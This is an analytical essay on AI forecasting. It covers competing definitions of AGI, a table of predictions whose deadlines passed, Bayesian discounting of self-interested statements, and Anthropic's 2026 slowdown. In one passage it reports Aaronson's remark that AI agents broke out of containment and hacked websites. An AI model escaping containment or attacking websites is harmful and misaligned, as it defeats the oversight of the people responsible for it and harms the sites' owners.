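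Journalists covering the launch differed on which definition of AGI Brockman was using. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, quoted the charter. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, wrote that OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans. The definitions differ because a system could be generally smarter than humans and still be unable to do most paid work, much of which is physical.

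### Two definitions with more content

Amodei has been much steadier, and in 2026 he still used his 2024 definition of "powerful AI". Besides having the abilities already described, the AI must use every tool available to a remote worker, more skillfully than the most capable people in the world, and work at 10 to 100 times human speed. His examples of the required intelligence include proving unsolved theorems, which AI has done, and writing extremely good novels, which it probably hasn't, so the definition can be partly met. He doesn't explain how to judge whether it has been fully met.

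In late 2025, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization outside Anthropic, tried to fill that gap. Its *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* interprets Anthropic's March 2025 statement to the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood took this to mean AI that could do three things with almost no human help: carry out AI research, do the remote part of scientific research at most companies and laboratories in most relevant fields, and do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. On this reading, the prediction was false if AI plainly can't do any of these by the start of July 2027.

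Redwood put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, and assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%. Because both numbers refer to the same thing, the outcome will favor one forecast over the other: Anthropic's by about eight to one if powerful AI arrives by then, and Redwood's by a little less than two to one if it doesn't. Amodei hasn't agreed to these conditions, though, and Redwood invited corrections in case it had misread the prediction.

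*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published with many coauthors in October 2025, defines AGI as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems on ten abilities drawn from a psychological theory of human intelligence, each worth ten points: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. A system must score all 100 points to count as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57.

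GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so the score rose by about one point a month between them. At that pace it would reach 100 in early 2029, but both models scored zero on storing long-term memories, so there is no trend to extend for that ability. A model with no lasting memory and perfect scores on everything else would get 90, which would make it seem much closer to a well-educated adult than it was. The score also measures abilities rather than work, so AI might meet the charter's criterion while well short of 100 if companies found ways around its poor memory.

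### AGI in 2027 or in 2050

In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it comes this century. The 2026 *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field by the investment firm Air Street Capital, includes the forecast "AGI 2027" but doesn't define AGI. The forecasters don't necessarily disagree about AI, even though their dates are 23 years apart.

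The panel's definition requires AI to beat 90th-percentile professionals in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, so the date of AGI depends on the occupation where this takes longest. Suppose a hypothetical forecaster expects AI to do this in a tenth of these occupations by 2027, in most by 2032, in nine-tenths by 2040 and in the last few by 2050. Each definition below gives a different AGI date for this same forecast.

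| What counts as AGI | Date |
|---|---|
| A language model that can do tasks nobody trained it for | 2023 |
| AI beats top professionals in some occupations | 2027 |
| AI beats them in most occupations | 2032 |
| AI beats them in every occupation | 2050 |

The panel's superforecasters, whose median forecast for AGI was 2047, expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks at 80% reliability by 2028. Someone using a looser definition of AGI could share that expectation and forecast AGI by 2028.

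The gap may still contain a real disagreement, but without a definition of "AGI 2027" nobody can tell how much, or score the forecast at the end of 2027. A supporter could already quote Brockman and say that AGI arrived a year early.

### Thresholds that stop mattering once AI reaches them

Companies benefit from a loose definition of AGI when they have a product to launch. Sceptics can make the definition stricter by naming something AI can't do and then, once AI has done it, saying it never mattered. Musser notes that the field changed its view of what separates people from machines after programs won at chess and Go, and again after chatbots.

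The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, calls this a "neverending shell game". In 2006, he writes, even his most conservative colleagues would have said that the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and hacked websites, or when AI solved Millennium Prize problems. By September 2026 both had happened, and he was tired of hearing that nobody had ever denied they would. He proposes imagining that the past few weeks' news was sent back to 2006. If people then would have seen the beginning of a singularity in it, he argues, we should too. He applies this test to himself and says that he was wrong about the century's greatest challenge and Yudkowsky was right.

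Aaronson is reconstructing what his colleagues would have said, and dated quotations would make a stronger case. His thought experiment also overlooks what else a reader in 2006 would have assumed on learning that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem. That reader would have expected AI to do many easier things as well, such as unloading a dishwasher, which Aaronson mentions he still does himself.

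People chose playing chess or proving famous theorems as thresholds for AGI because humans who can do these things can usually do many others. AI's abilities are far more uneven, so a threshold can turn out to be a poor proxy for general intelligence. Often nobody can find this out until a machine reaches the threshold and still fails at ordinary tasks. Someone who then gives the threshold less weight has learned something and isn't necessarily cheating.

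But the reply only justifies a smaller update. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance that AI has become general. They think AI is 80% likely to solve a Millennium Prize problem if it is general and 2% likely if it isn't. When AI solves one, their credence should rise to 82%. Then they learn that the same AI can't organize a wedding, a failure they consider 10% likely if it is general and 90% likely if it isn't. If the two pieces of evidence are otherwise unrelated, their credence should fall to 33%. The failure justifies reversing most of the increase, but a sceptic who goes all the way back to 10% is ignoring the evidence from the solved problem.

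The excuse that a threshold was a poor proxy for general intelligence also becomes less convincing each time a sceptic uses it. People who name a threshold usually imply that AI won't reach it for a long time. If AI reaches five in a row early, all five may have been poor proxies, but the sceptic still underestimated the speed of AI progress five times and should expect AI to reach the sixth sooner too.

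"No backsies" is a good rule for criteria, but beliefs should change with the evidence. If AI progress stopped for ten years, for example, Aaronson should become less confident that the singularity had started in 2026.

### When a redefinition is fair

Definitions of AGI sometimes need to change. A change is fair, rather than merely convenient, if the forecaster announces it before the result is known, still scores the old criterion, and gives a reason that would have applied equally if the result had gone the other way. The new criterion must also be one that AI could fail to meet, or could meet when the forecaster would rather it didn't.

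OpenAI's removal of AGI from its contract doesn't look especially defensive. It came four months before Astra, and OpenAI's stated reason, a wish for predictable terms, would have made just as much sense if Astra had been a disappointment. Brockman's description of AGI as a "spiritual concept" does look defensive. Altman had publicly doubted the word for a year, but nobody offered this new meaning before the launch briefing, and OpenAI didn't assess Astra against the old one. Hermes overstates the problem in calling the charter's wording unfalsifiable, because someone could list the main kinds of paid work, weight each by total wages and count those in which Astra beats the people who do it. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, concludes that the public evidence doesn't yet show AI outperforming people at most economically valuable work.

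Brockman also described AGI as a "gray, fuzzy thing", but told reporters, "I think we're there." The fuzziness would be an equally good reason not to say so. If AGI is a spiritual concept, no observation could count against the claim that AI has reached it. In his defense, Brockman presented the claim as a personal view, and Willison found the charter's definition unchanged in April.

Marcus has changed criteria twice, which makes him a useful comparison. When he and Brundage adjusted two of their bet's tasks, the redefinition was fair. They did it openly, years before the deadline and before there was any result to score under the old rules. They made one task harder and the other easier, and AI could still pass or fail either.

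His reply to the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to classify. He argued only after the result that it wasn't a general success, because other fields lack proof-checking software like Lean. But that reason was partly on record from 2024, and it would also have applied if AI had failed. His argument could also be proved wrong if AI made comparable discoveries in medicine, which has no such software. However, he did not give an updated count of how many of the bet's ten tasks AI had completed.

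Marcus also coauthored *A Definition of AGI*, which uses a well-educated adult as its standard. That standard is lower than the bet's in some respects, because few well-educated adults could win a Pulitzer or a Nobel. If a model ever scores 100 on the paper's scale, it will be AGI by a definition Marcus endorsed in advance, even if it can't write a prizewinning book.

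## What forecasters say when a deadline passes

A date is harder to reinterpret after the fact than the meaning of AGI. Several company leaders and researchers have predicted when AI would do specific things, and some of their deadlines have passed. *2025 in AI predictions* and AI Forecast Ledger recorded the wording of most of the claims below. A dash in the last column means no later statement is widely known, though the forecaster may have made one on a podcast or in a reply that few people read.

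| Author and date | Claim | Deadline | Outcome by early December 2026 | Later statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | "People should stop training radiologists now", since deep learning will do better "within five years" | 2021 | The number of US radiologists grew | Withdrew it |
| Amodei, March 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed | June 2026: AI writes "most of the code at major AI companies" |
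| Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | End of 2025 | Missed on most readings | Gave new dates |
| Altman, January 2025 | "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and change companies' output "materially" | End of 2025 | Agents came, but output changed little | August 2026: "we've all been too ambitious on timelines" |
| Brundage, 2025 | AI that could cause billions in damage or hundreds of deaths: "the answer seems to be this year" | End of 2025 | Probably missed | — |
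| OpenAI, October 2025 | "Plausible" that it will have an "intern-level AI research assistant" | September 2026 | Met, according to OpenAI | Announced success |
| Musk, 2025 | Digital superintelligence this year or "next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Not met so far | August 2026: gave a new date |
| François Chollet, 2025 | The AI bubble bursts in 2026: "What cannot go on forever eventually stops" | End of 2026 | Open | — |
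| Anthropic, March 2025 | "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Open | June 2026: "a year or two longer" |
| Musk, August 2026 | AI can do "anything digital" at "a superhuman level" | End of 2027 | Open | September 2026: 2027 or 2028 |

In April 2024 Musk gave a date 20 months away, and in August 2026 he gave one 16 months away. Marcus thinks he "quietly" pushed back the same prediction. That is a little unfair, because the newer claim covers every digital task and excludes physical ones, while the earlier "smarter than any one human" could mean many things. A few weeks later Musk added another year, as Mehta (2026) reported in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*. His worst statement is the one from 2025, because "for sure", unlike "probably", leaves no room for bad luck. Yet in August 2026 he gave a date a year later without mentioning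 that he had been certain of 2026.

Amodei's forecast about code was too early but right about the direction. Anthropic put AI's share of its merged code at 80% for May 2026, eight months after the deadline and still short of the 90% he had forecast. By September, Narayanan wrote that AI produced nearly all the code at many companies. Even if the forecast had come true in 2025, it would have meant less than it seemed to. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's analysis of Anthropic's predictions, points out that in autumn 2025 AI was probably already writing most of the company's committed code, while employees reported that it made them only 20–40% faster.

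Brundage's claim was about what AI could do, so it could be true without any damage occurring. Taylor found no strong indication that AI had reached that level in 2025. But Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had created the potential to disrupt finance and critical infrastructure. If he is right, Brundage was only a few months early. Amodei was arguing for regulation, though, and Mythos Preview is his own company's model.

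Hinton forecast that software would read scans better than people by 2021, and he recommended that we stop training radiologists. The evidence mostly counts against the recommendation. The Ledger cites a 17.3% rise in the number of US radiologists between 2014 and 2023. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) adds that the Mayo Clinic, which uses AI heavily in radiology, has 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. Stopping training would have been a mistake, but these numbers don't measure whether the forecast was right.

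Sceptics rarely give dates for a collapse or a plateau. Chollet, an AI researcher who doubts that bigger language models will lead to general intelligence, gave a year for the bubble to burst, but he put a question mark after it and didn't say how far share prices or revenue would have to fall. Taylor G. Lunt made a more testable prediction, that AI won't substantially speed up software projects by the end of 2027. Lunt said that a game of 2025 quality made in a single month by July 2027 could prove it wrong.

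### When silence is evidence

Silence after a missed deadline is evidence of bad faith only if the forecaster would have spoken up after a success. The table shows three invented types of forecaster. Its last two columns give the chance that each type would behave in a certain way after a single miss, and after one hit and one miss.

| Type | Mentions hits | Mentions misses | Silent about the miss | Announces the hit, silent about the miss |
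|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 80% | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Quiet | 10% | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Selective | 80% | 10% | 90% | 72% |

After one silent miss, an outsider has some reason to think the forecaster isn't candid, but can't tell a selective forecaster from a quiet one who never revisits any forecast. If the forecaster has also announced a hit, the odds that they are selective rather than quiet are eight times what they were initially.

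A forecaster's silence when offered a bet sometimes shows almost nothing about their confidence. Marcus twice offered to bet Musk $1 million that Musk's predictions would fail, and Musk never replied. In *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, Marcus reports that an investor offered to raise the first bet to $10 million. But Musk is rich enough to ignore such an offer even if he is sure of winning.

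Forecasters may also have innocent reasons for not mentioning a miss. The wording may be so vague that the author thinks the claim came true, or part of it may have come true. The author may never have thought of it as a forecast, which is easy to believe of Chollet's remark and of Altman's "we may see". An outsider can check that last explanation by seeing whether the same person claims credit for an equally cautious statement that turns out well.

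### OpenAI's research intern

In an October 2025 livestream, Altman said "we think it is plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026, as quoted by Chen (2026) in *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". At a developer conference later that month, Altman said the company had predicted this a year earlier, according to Constantin (2026) in *'We now have an AI research intern'*. He called the statement a prediction after the goal was reached, but if OpenAI had missed the date, he could have pointed out that he had only said it was plausible.

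OpenAI defined the intern as a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person several days. In March, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) had already described an "autonomous AI research intern" for work that takes a person a few days. "Autonomous" suggests less supervision than "under human direction", although the October word "assistant" fits the final definition well enough. The definition doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed.

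Much of OpenAI's evidence is about how heavily its researchers use AI agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth more than $7,000. For every eight-hour day of human work in the research organization, agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 days. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes the 3.1 as a measure of how much work people hand to agents, and says it doesn't show how many researchers the agents could replace. The figure also includes time agents spend on work that fails.

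A person had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over six months. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded those with uncertain results. Tejal Patwardhan, a research lead at OpenAI, said at the conference that its models now complete over a third of day-long research tasks with no human help. Agents still did very little high-level planning.

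Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI chose the goal, the definition and the measurements, and also graded its own work. OpenAI was fairly open about the weaknesses. It called its measurements preliminary and noted that researchers were running a record number of experiments partly because they had more computing power. Its claim is also believable, because it fits the mix of good engineering and poor judgment that Kirgis and colleagues found in their agents. But OpenAI set no required success rate, so it could have announced the same success with a considerably weaker model.

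In January 2025, Altman said that AI agents might change what companies produce, a claim TIME quoted at the time. In June, he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that 2025 had "seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work". That was fair for programming, but he left out the earlier claim about companies' output.

The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* reports that in August 2026 Altman conceded he had expected disruption soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023, and now thought the economy had far more inertia than he had realized. He deserves some credit for admitting this. But he said "we've all" been too ambitious and didn't name any OpenAI forecast that had been wrong, though he had named the goal and the date when OpenAI succeeded.

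### What Altman says he believed in 2025

Around September 1, 2026, Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that a year earlier he hadn't thought "we would be on a short-term trajectory to superintelligence", and that he now thought it might happen. Taken at face value, this is an update toward shorter timelines. Marcus, who quotes the remark, calls it a whopper and replies that thirteen months earlier Altman was saying GPT-5 could do anything a PhD could. That is weak evidence against Altman, because matching people with PhDs falls far short of superintelligence.

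Altman's other statements from 2025 are a better check. In June he wrote that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence". In September, almost exactly a year before the interview with Heath, he told *Die Welt* that "in another couple of years" AI would very plausibly make scientific discoveries that people can't make alone. Fortune (2025) quotes him as adding that this would start to feel like superintelligence. A couple of years from then is about autumn 2027, which most people would call short-term.

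But OpenAI also published a more cautious forecast in 2025, quoted in *2025 in AI predictions*. The company expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. This forecast supports Altman's memory of having expected slower progress, and the Navier–Stokes solution showed that the forecast was too cautious. Altman probably did shorten his timeline during the year, though by less than he told Heath.

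If Altman misremembered, his error was the reverse of the flattering ones Tetlock's experts made, since he remembered being less confident of something that now looks likelier. This makes the recent change seem larger, which is useful to someone about to launch a new model. It could also be an honest slip, because "short-term" might mean a few months to someone who works on the problem every day.

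### Anthropic's forecast for early 2027

Anthropic's deadline is close but hasn't passed. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that the forecast was still roughly the company's view. Greenblatt thought it only 6% likely to come true but gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all. He didn't want to wait until July 2027 to judge it, and Anthropic had published hardly any predictions for the months in between, so he constructed some.

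Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic would finish training powerful AI at the start of March 2027 and worked backward, mostly by compressing the *AI 2027* timeline to 60% of its length. On this path, AI makes the company's research engineers 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost 3 times by June and about 5 times by September. AI does essentially all research engineering by December and all AI research by February 2027. Greenblatt himself expected only about a twofold speedup by early 2027, mainly because METR's trend pointed to an 80% time horizon of three hours at the end of 2026.

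AI has moved faster than Greenblatt expected. In May, METR published a result of just over three hours, more than seven months ahead of that trend. In August, Anthropic's staff estimated their coding speedup at 4x, which is close to the path. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2x was close to Greenblatt's expectation, but METR's November report suggested that Kokotajlo had discounted the staff's answers too heavily. Given this evidence, Greenblatt's 6% now looks low. Even so, most of the *AI 2027* group's methods put a Superhuman AI Researcher in July 2027 or later, and the path requires AI to take over AI research by February. Anthropic will probably miss its date, but perhaps by much less than Greenblatt expected.

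Amodei's wording has moved later. In January 2026 he put powerful AI one or two years away, or further. In June he wrote that it was likely if the scaling laws held "for only a year or two longer", which means mid-2027 to mid-2028. The early end of his range has moved back by roughly eight months since March 2025, which could be explained by 15 months having passed without powerful AI. He doesn't mention the earlier date in the June passage, so someone who read only that essay wouldn't know the date had moved, though he didn't owe anyone an admission yet.

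On November 30 Amodei published another essay, calling for a speed limit on AI development. He warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human involvement, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), which gives no new date for powerful AI. Amodei also revealed that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mostly to improve security and alignment.

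That delay partly excuses Anthropic if powerful AI doesn't arrive on time. The 2025 forecast made no exception for a deliberate slowdown, but it would be unreasonable to hold a safety measure against the company. But a six-week delay can excuse a miss of only about six weeks, so if AI still can't automate research in July 2027, Amodei will have to explain what else he got wrong.

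## Money, advocacy and the price of changing one's mind

Amodei announced Anthropic's six-week delay on November 30, 2026, eleven days after the company's shares began trading. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the share sale raised $81 billion, the most on record. Whether people point to the money or the delay will depend on whether they trust Amodei. A statement someone has an incentive to make may still be true, but it is weaker evidence of what they believe, because they have a reason to say it either way.

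### How much to discount an interested statement

Bayes' rule shows how much to discount a claim that benefits the speaker. Suppose a company leader would say that AGI is coming "soon" with probability 0.9 if they believed it and 0.6 if they didn't, because the word attracts investors. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so an outsider who thought it 50% likely that the leader believed this should move to 60% after hearing the statement. Now suppose the leader says something that could lose the company money, such as that it should hold back its main product because the product is dangerous. If the probability of saying this is 0.3 for a leader who believes it and 0.05 for one who doesn't, the ratio is 6, and the outsider should move from 50% to 86%.

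| Statement | Chance if the leader believes it | Chance if not | Effect on the odds if the leader says it | Effect if the leader doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap ("soon") | 0.9 | 0.6 | × 1.5 | × 0.25 |
| Costly ("we should hold this back") | 0.3 | 0.05 | × 6 | × 0.74 |

As the last column shows, a leader who doesn't say "soon" when given the chance reveals more than one who does, because nearly everyone who believed it would have said it. By this reasoning, Altman's admission in August 2026 that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines" was better evidence of his views than any of his optimistic remarks. Leaders reveal little by not making a statement that goes against their own interests, since most who believed it would keep quiet too.

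If the same leader says "soon" in ten interviews, multiplying the odds by 1.5 for each one, or by about 58 in total, overstates the evidence, because the same interest may explain all ten statements.

The rule also concerns only what the leader believes, which may be wrong. To judge whether the belief is likely to be accurate, an outsider needs a track record, and company leaders did fairly well on Todd's scoring. Finally, someone has to choose the probabilities. A hostile reader can replace 0.6 with 0.9 and learn nothing from anything the leader says. That is consistent only if the reader would choose the same number for an ally with the same interests.

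### Forecasters who want to look well informed

People without shares to sell still have reputations to protect. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, model forecasters who mainly want to seem well informed. The forecasters start from a shared view, and each has some private evidence. An honest forecast is an average of the two, weighted by reliability.

Suppose the shared view is that AGI will arrive in 2040, and one forecaster's research points to 2030. If both are equally reliable, the honest forecast is 2035. Readers who assume the forecast is honest can infer that the research pointed to 2030. But the forecaster's own best guess is 2035, so they expect research that pointed to 2030 to look poor once the truth is known. They would rather have readers think it pointed to 2035, and for that they have to publish a date halfway between 2035 and 2040.

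Leaning toward the crowd works only while readers trust the forecaster. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that once readers expect it, forecasts stop leaning that way and become less precise instead. A forecast of "within a few years" is harder to prove wrong than one of 2029.

Contests have the opposite effect. When only the most accurate forecaster wins, forecasters have an incentive to lean toward their private evidence and publish, say, 2033. If AGI does come much earlier than the crowd expects, few rivals will have guessed it, so the winner will share the prize with fewer people. Public argument about AI is partly a contest of this kind, because whoever first makes the correct prediction becomes famous.

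The two motives affect forecasts differently. In a contest, unusually bold forecasts tend to overshoot, as the studies of economic forecasters cited by Ottaviani and Sørensen found. In *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, Mitchell and Pearce studied economists on a *Wall Street Journal* panel. Their results fit the idea that independent forecasters make more radical predictions than forecasters at financial institutions, perhaps because they gain more from attention and have no employer to embarrass. Most of the panel couldn't beat a rule that assumes no change. Researchers could run the same test on forecasts of AI benchmarks, where there are plenty of results, but not on forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

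Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that forecasters don't care what anyone does with their forecasts. This poorly describes an executive who needs investors or a campaigner who wants a treaty. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, a later survey of this research by Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), includes the bias that such interests create in the same model as reputation and contests.

Reputation also affects how people revise. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, consider a manager who adjusts an investment as news comes in and wants to look like a fast learner. Early on, the manager exaggerates new information, because able people have good information and act on it boldly. Later, a big change would imply that the earlier information was bad, so the manager becomes too reluctant to adjust the investment.

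We would therefore expect newcomers to the AI debate to overreact to each new AI system and veterans to underreact. Kokotajlo and Lifland don't fit the prediction about veterans very well, since they made large revisions in both directions after years of publishing forecasts. Marcus and Yudkowsky have argued for their central claims for much longer and have changed them little. That fits the model, but it could also be because they think nothing has happened yet to refute them.

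### What audiences punish

Forecasters have some reason to fear looking foolish for changing their minds. In *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?*, Tamar Kreps, Kristin Laurin and Anna Merritt (2017) report 15 studies in which more than 5,500 participants read about a political or business leader who had switched sides on an issue. The leader had first defended the old position on either moral grounds or practical ones, such as its effect on the economy. Participants judged leaders who had abandoned a moral position to be more hypocritical than those who had abandoned a practical one, and usually less effective and less worthy of support. Even participants who agreed with the new position judged them more hypocritical.

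*Staying the Course* (Dorison and colleagues, 2022) found that participants trusted people who kept putting resources into a failing plan more than people who abandoned one. Participants also gave them more money in a game where the recipient could keep it all. This trust was justified, because those who had stuck with the failing plan returned more. But trustworthiness is a different quality from forecasting skill, so an audience that treats stubbornness as a sign of good character may be right about the character and still end up with a worse forecaster.

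None of these participants were judging AI forecasts, so the size of the penalty may not carry over. If the pattern does, forecasters should face a fairly small penalty for changing a date, because a date isn't a moral commitment. Amodei should also face a fairly small one for changing his mind about slowing down, because he objected to the 2023 proposal for a pause on practical grounds, asking what anyone would do with the extra time. Yudkowsky and Soares would face a much larger penalty for retreating, since they have asked people to treat a halt as a matter of survival.

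### The reception of a longer forecast

Revising the *AI 2027* timeline brought Kokotajlo and his colleagues unflattering press coverage. In November 2025 he posted on X that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario", and at the end of the year the group published its new model. Newspapers picked up the story in January. The Irish Examiner's headline, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, made a revised forecast sound like a postponed event.

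The article was fairer than its headline. It mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had longer timelines, and it quoted an outside expert who thought many others had also lengthened their timelines. But it compared 2027 with "the early 2030s", which made the revision look larger than the change in anyone's median. It also repeated Marcus's description of the scenario as a "work of fiction" and of some of its conclusions as "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". He had been talking about the original scenario, but in an article about the revision, he seemed to be judging the revision.

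The group replied with a clarification that listed its members' past forecasts as far back as 2018, when Kokotajlo's answers on Metaculus implied a median of about 2070. It also changed its website to display his settings by default, and added a paragraph to the foreword of *AI 2027* about how uncertain its authors had been. Forecasters who only wanted to protect a reputation for foresight would have been unlikely to volunteer the 2070 median.

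Some of the bad coverage was the group's own fault, because it had put the year in the title. But it still gives other forecasters a reason to keep small revisions to themselves, since publishing one risks a headline about a large one and nobody notices if they say nothing. Forecasters have probably changed their minds more often than the public record shows.

A published revision is better evidence of what forecasters believe when it harms their interests. The longer forecast brought ridicule and weakened the group's case for urgency, while the shorter one in November 2026 strengthened its case for a pause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the group would publish a longer forecast with probability 0.6 if it believed the forecast and 0.05 if it didn't, and a shorter one with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3. Publishing the longer forecast then multiplies the odds that the group believed it by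 12, and publishing the shorter one multiplies them by 3. Both forecasts are probably sincere, but the November one is the better one to check first for motivated reasoning.

### What each camp stands to gain

Anthropic filed publicly for its share sale on October 26, 2026. The price investors will pay depends partly on how much they expect from AI, so a forecast that powerful AI is close also helps sell the shares. Ortutay describes Amodei as a billionaire, so more money may matter less to him than the company's lead over its rivals.

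Some forecasters invest on their own forecasts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", then started a hedge fund of the same name. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion. Buying shares is good evidence that he believed his forecast, since he loses money if he is wrong. Optimistic essays he writes while holding those shares are weaker evidence, because they may help raise the price.

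People who warn of disaster need money too. In December 2025, a few months after Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out, MIRI began its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. The AI Futures Project also depends on donations. Donors who fear that AI will arrive soon have more reason to give now, so both groups have some financial interest in raising alarm. But when Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. His refusal is strong evidence that he thought the company was being reckless, but it is not evidence about whether AGI will arrive in 2027 or 2032.

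Sceptics have the same kind of interest in their positions, though with less money at stake. Marcus writes a newsletter and published a book, *Taming Silicon Valley*, in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI Snake Oil* that year and renamed their newsletter after their thesis. Their new nonprofit is called the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, so it would lose half its subject if the bottlenecks disappeared. Kapoor and colleagues have limited this problem by saying at the outset that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, so a rapid transformation of society would contradict their position, but rapid technical progress alone would not.

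| Who | What they gain when people share their view | What it would cost them to say |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Investors, customers, recruits | That powerful AI is ten years away |
| Aschenbrenner | Higher prices for his fund's AI shares | That AI spending has peaked |
| AI Futures Project | Donations, influence on policy | That AGI will probably come after 2045 |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Donations, readers, support for a halt | That alignment is turning out to be easier than they thought |
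| Marcus | Readers and subscribers | That language models reason reliably after all |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Readers, funding for the new lab | That institutions no longer slow AI down |

The sums differ enormously, but a small income can matter more to the person who lives on it than another billion does to a billionaire. A reader who discounts only the executives' views, or only the campaigners', is using the rule to favor one side.

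### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, 2026, about six weeks before Anthropic's public filing. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first of these, and the other two required others to act. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

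Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied five days later that all the proposals would benefit Anthropic. Amodei wanted the government to require rivals to adopt the testing and auditing that Anthropic already had. Karpf expected the evaluators, who would sit among Anthropic's staff for a fraction of the staff's pay, to end up applying for jobs there. He thought Amodei's concern was genuine but came second to his commercial ambitions, because Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

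Events the following week seemed to support Karpf. The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) cited three sources who said Anthropic might release a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum after GPT-6 Astra. Hsiao (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly weighs a new model, outside safety auditors*, described the company's difficulty in persuading investors that its AI was competitive while also showing that it was willing to move more slowly than it could.

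But self-interest could explain any position Amodei took, so it gives no particular reason to doubt his September call for a slowdown. A slowdown would protect Anthropic's lead if it was ahead, as Karpf believed, and would give it time to catch up if it was losing ground to OpenAI. Had Amodei called for full speed, a critic could have attributed that to the coming share sale. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had already predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance or using frightening scenarios as marketing.

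In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). Pachocki and Zhao have no reason to protect Anthropic's position, though all the leading companies might gain from rules that smaller ones can't afford to follow. The statement was milder than Amodei's essay because it asked for the ability to slow development without calling for a slowdown.

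Quartz (2026) reported that Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of Anthropic had called for a way to jointly slow or temporarily pause frontier AI in a post published before Amodei's September essay. The essay went one step beyond a position the company already held, which makes it less likely that Amodei invented his concern because of the share sale.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Amodei would have published the September essay with probability 0.6 if he believed the danger had grown sharply, and 0.3 if he didn't. Its publication then doubles the odds that he believed it. That factor of 2 is higher than the 1.5 for saying "soon", because some investors might dislike a chief executive who wants to slow down, but it is well below 6.

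Amodei's November announcement involved a larger sacrifice. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that besides delaying the next model, Anthropic had stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, and some launches had slipped as a result. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior model builders. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

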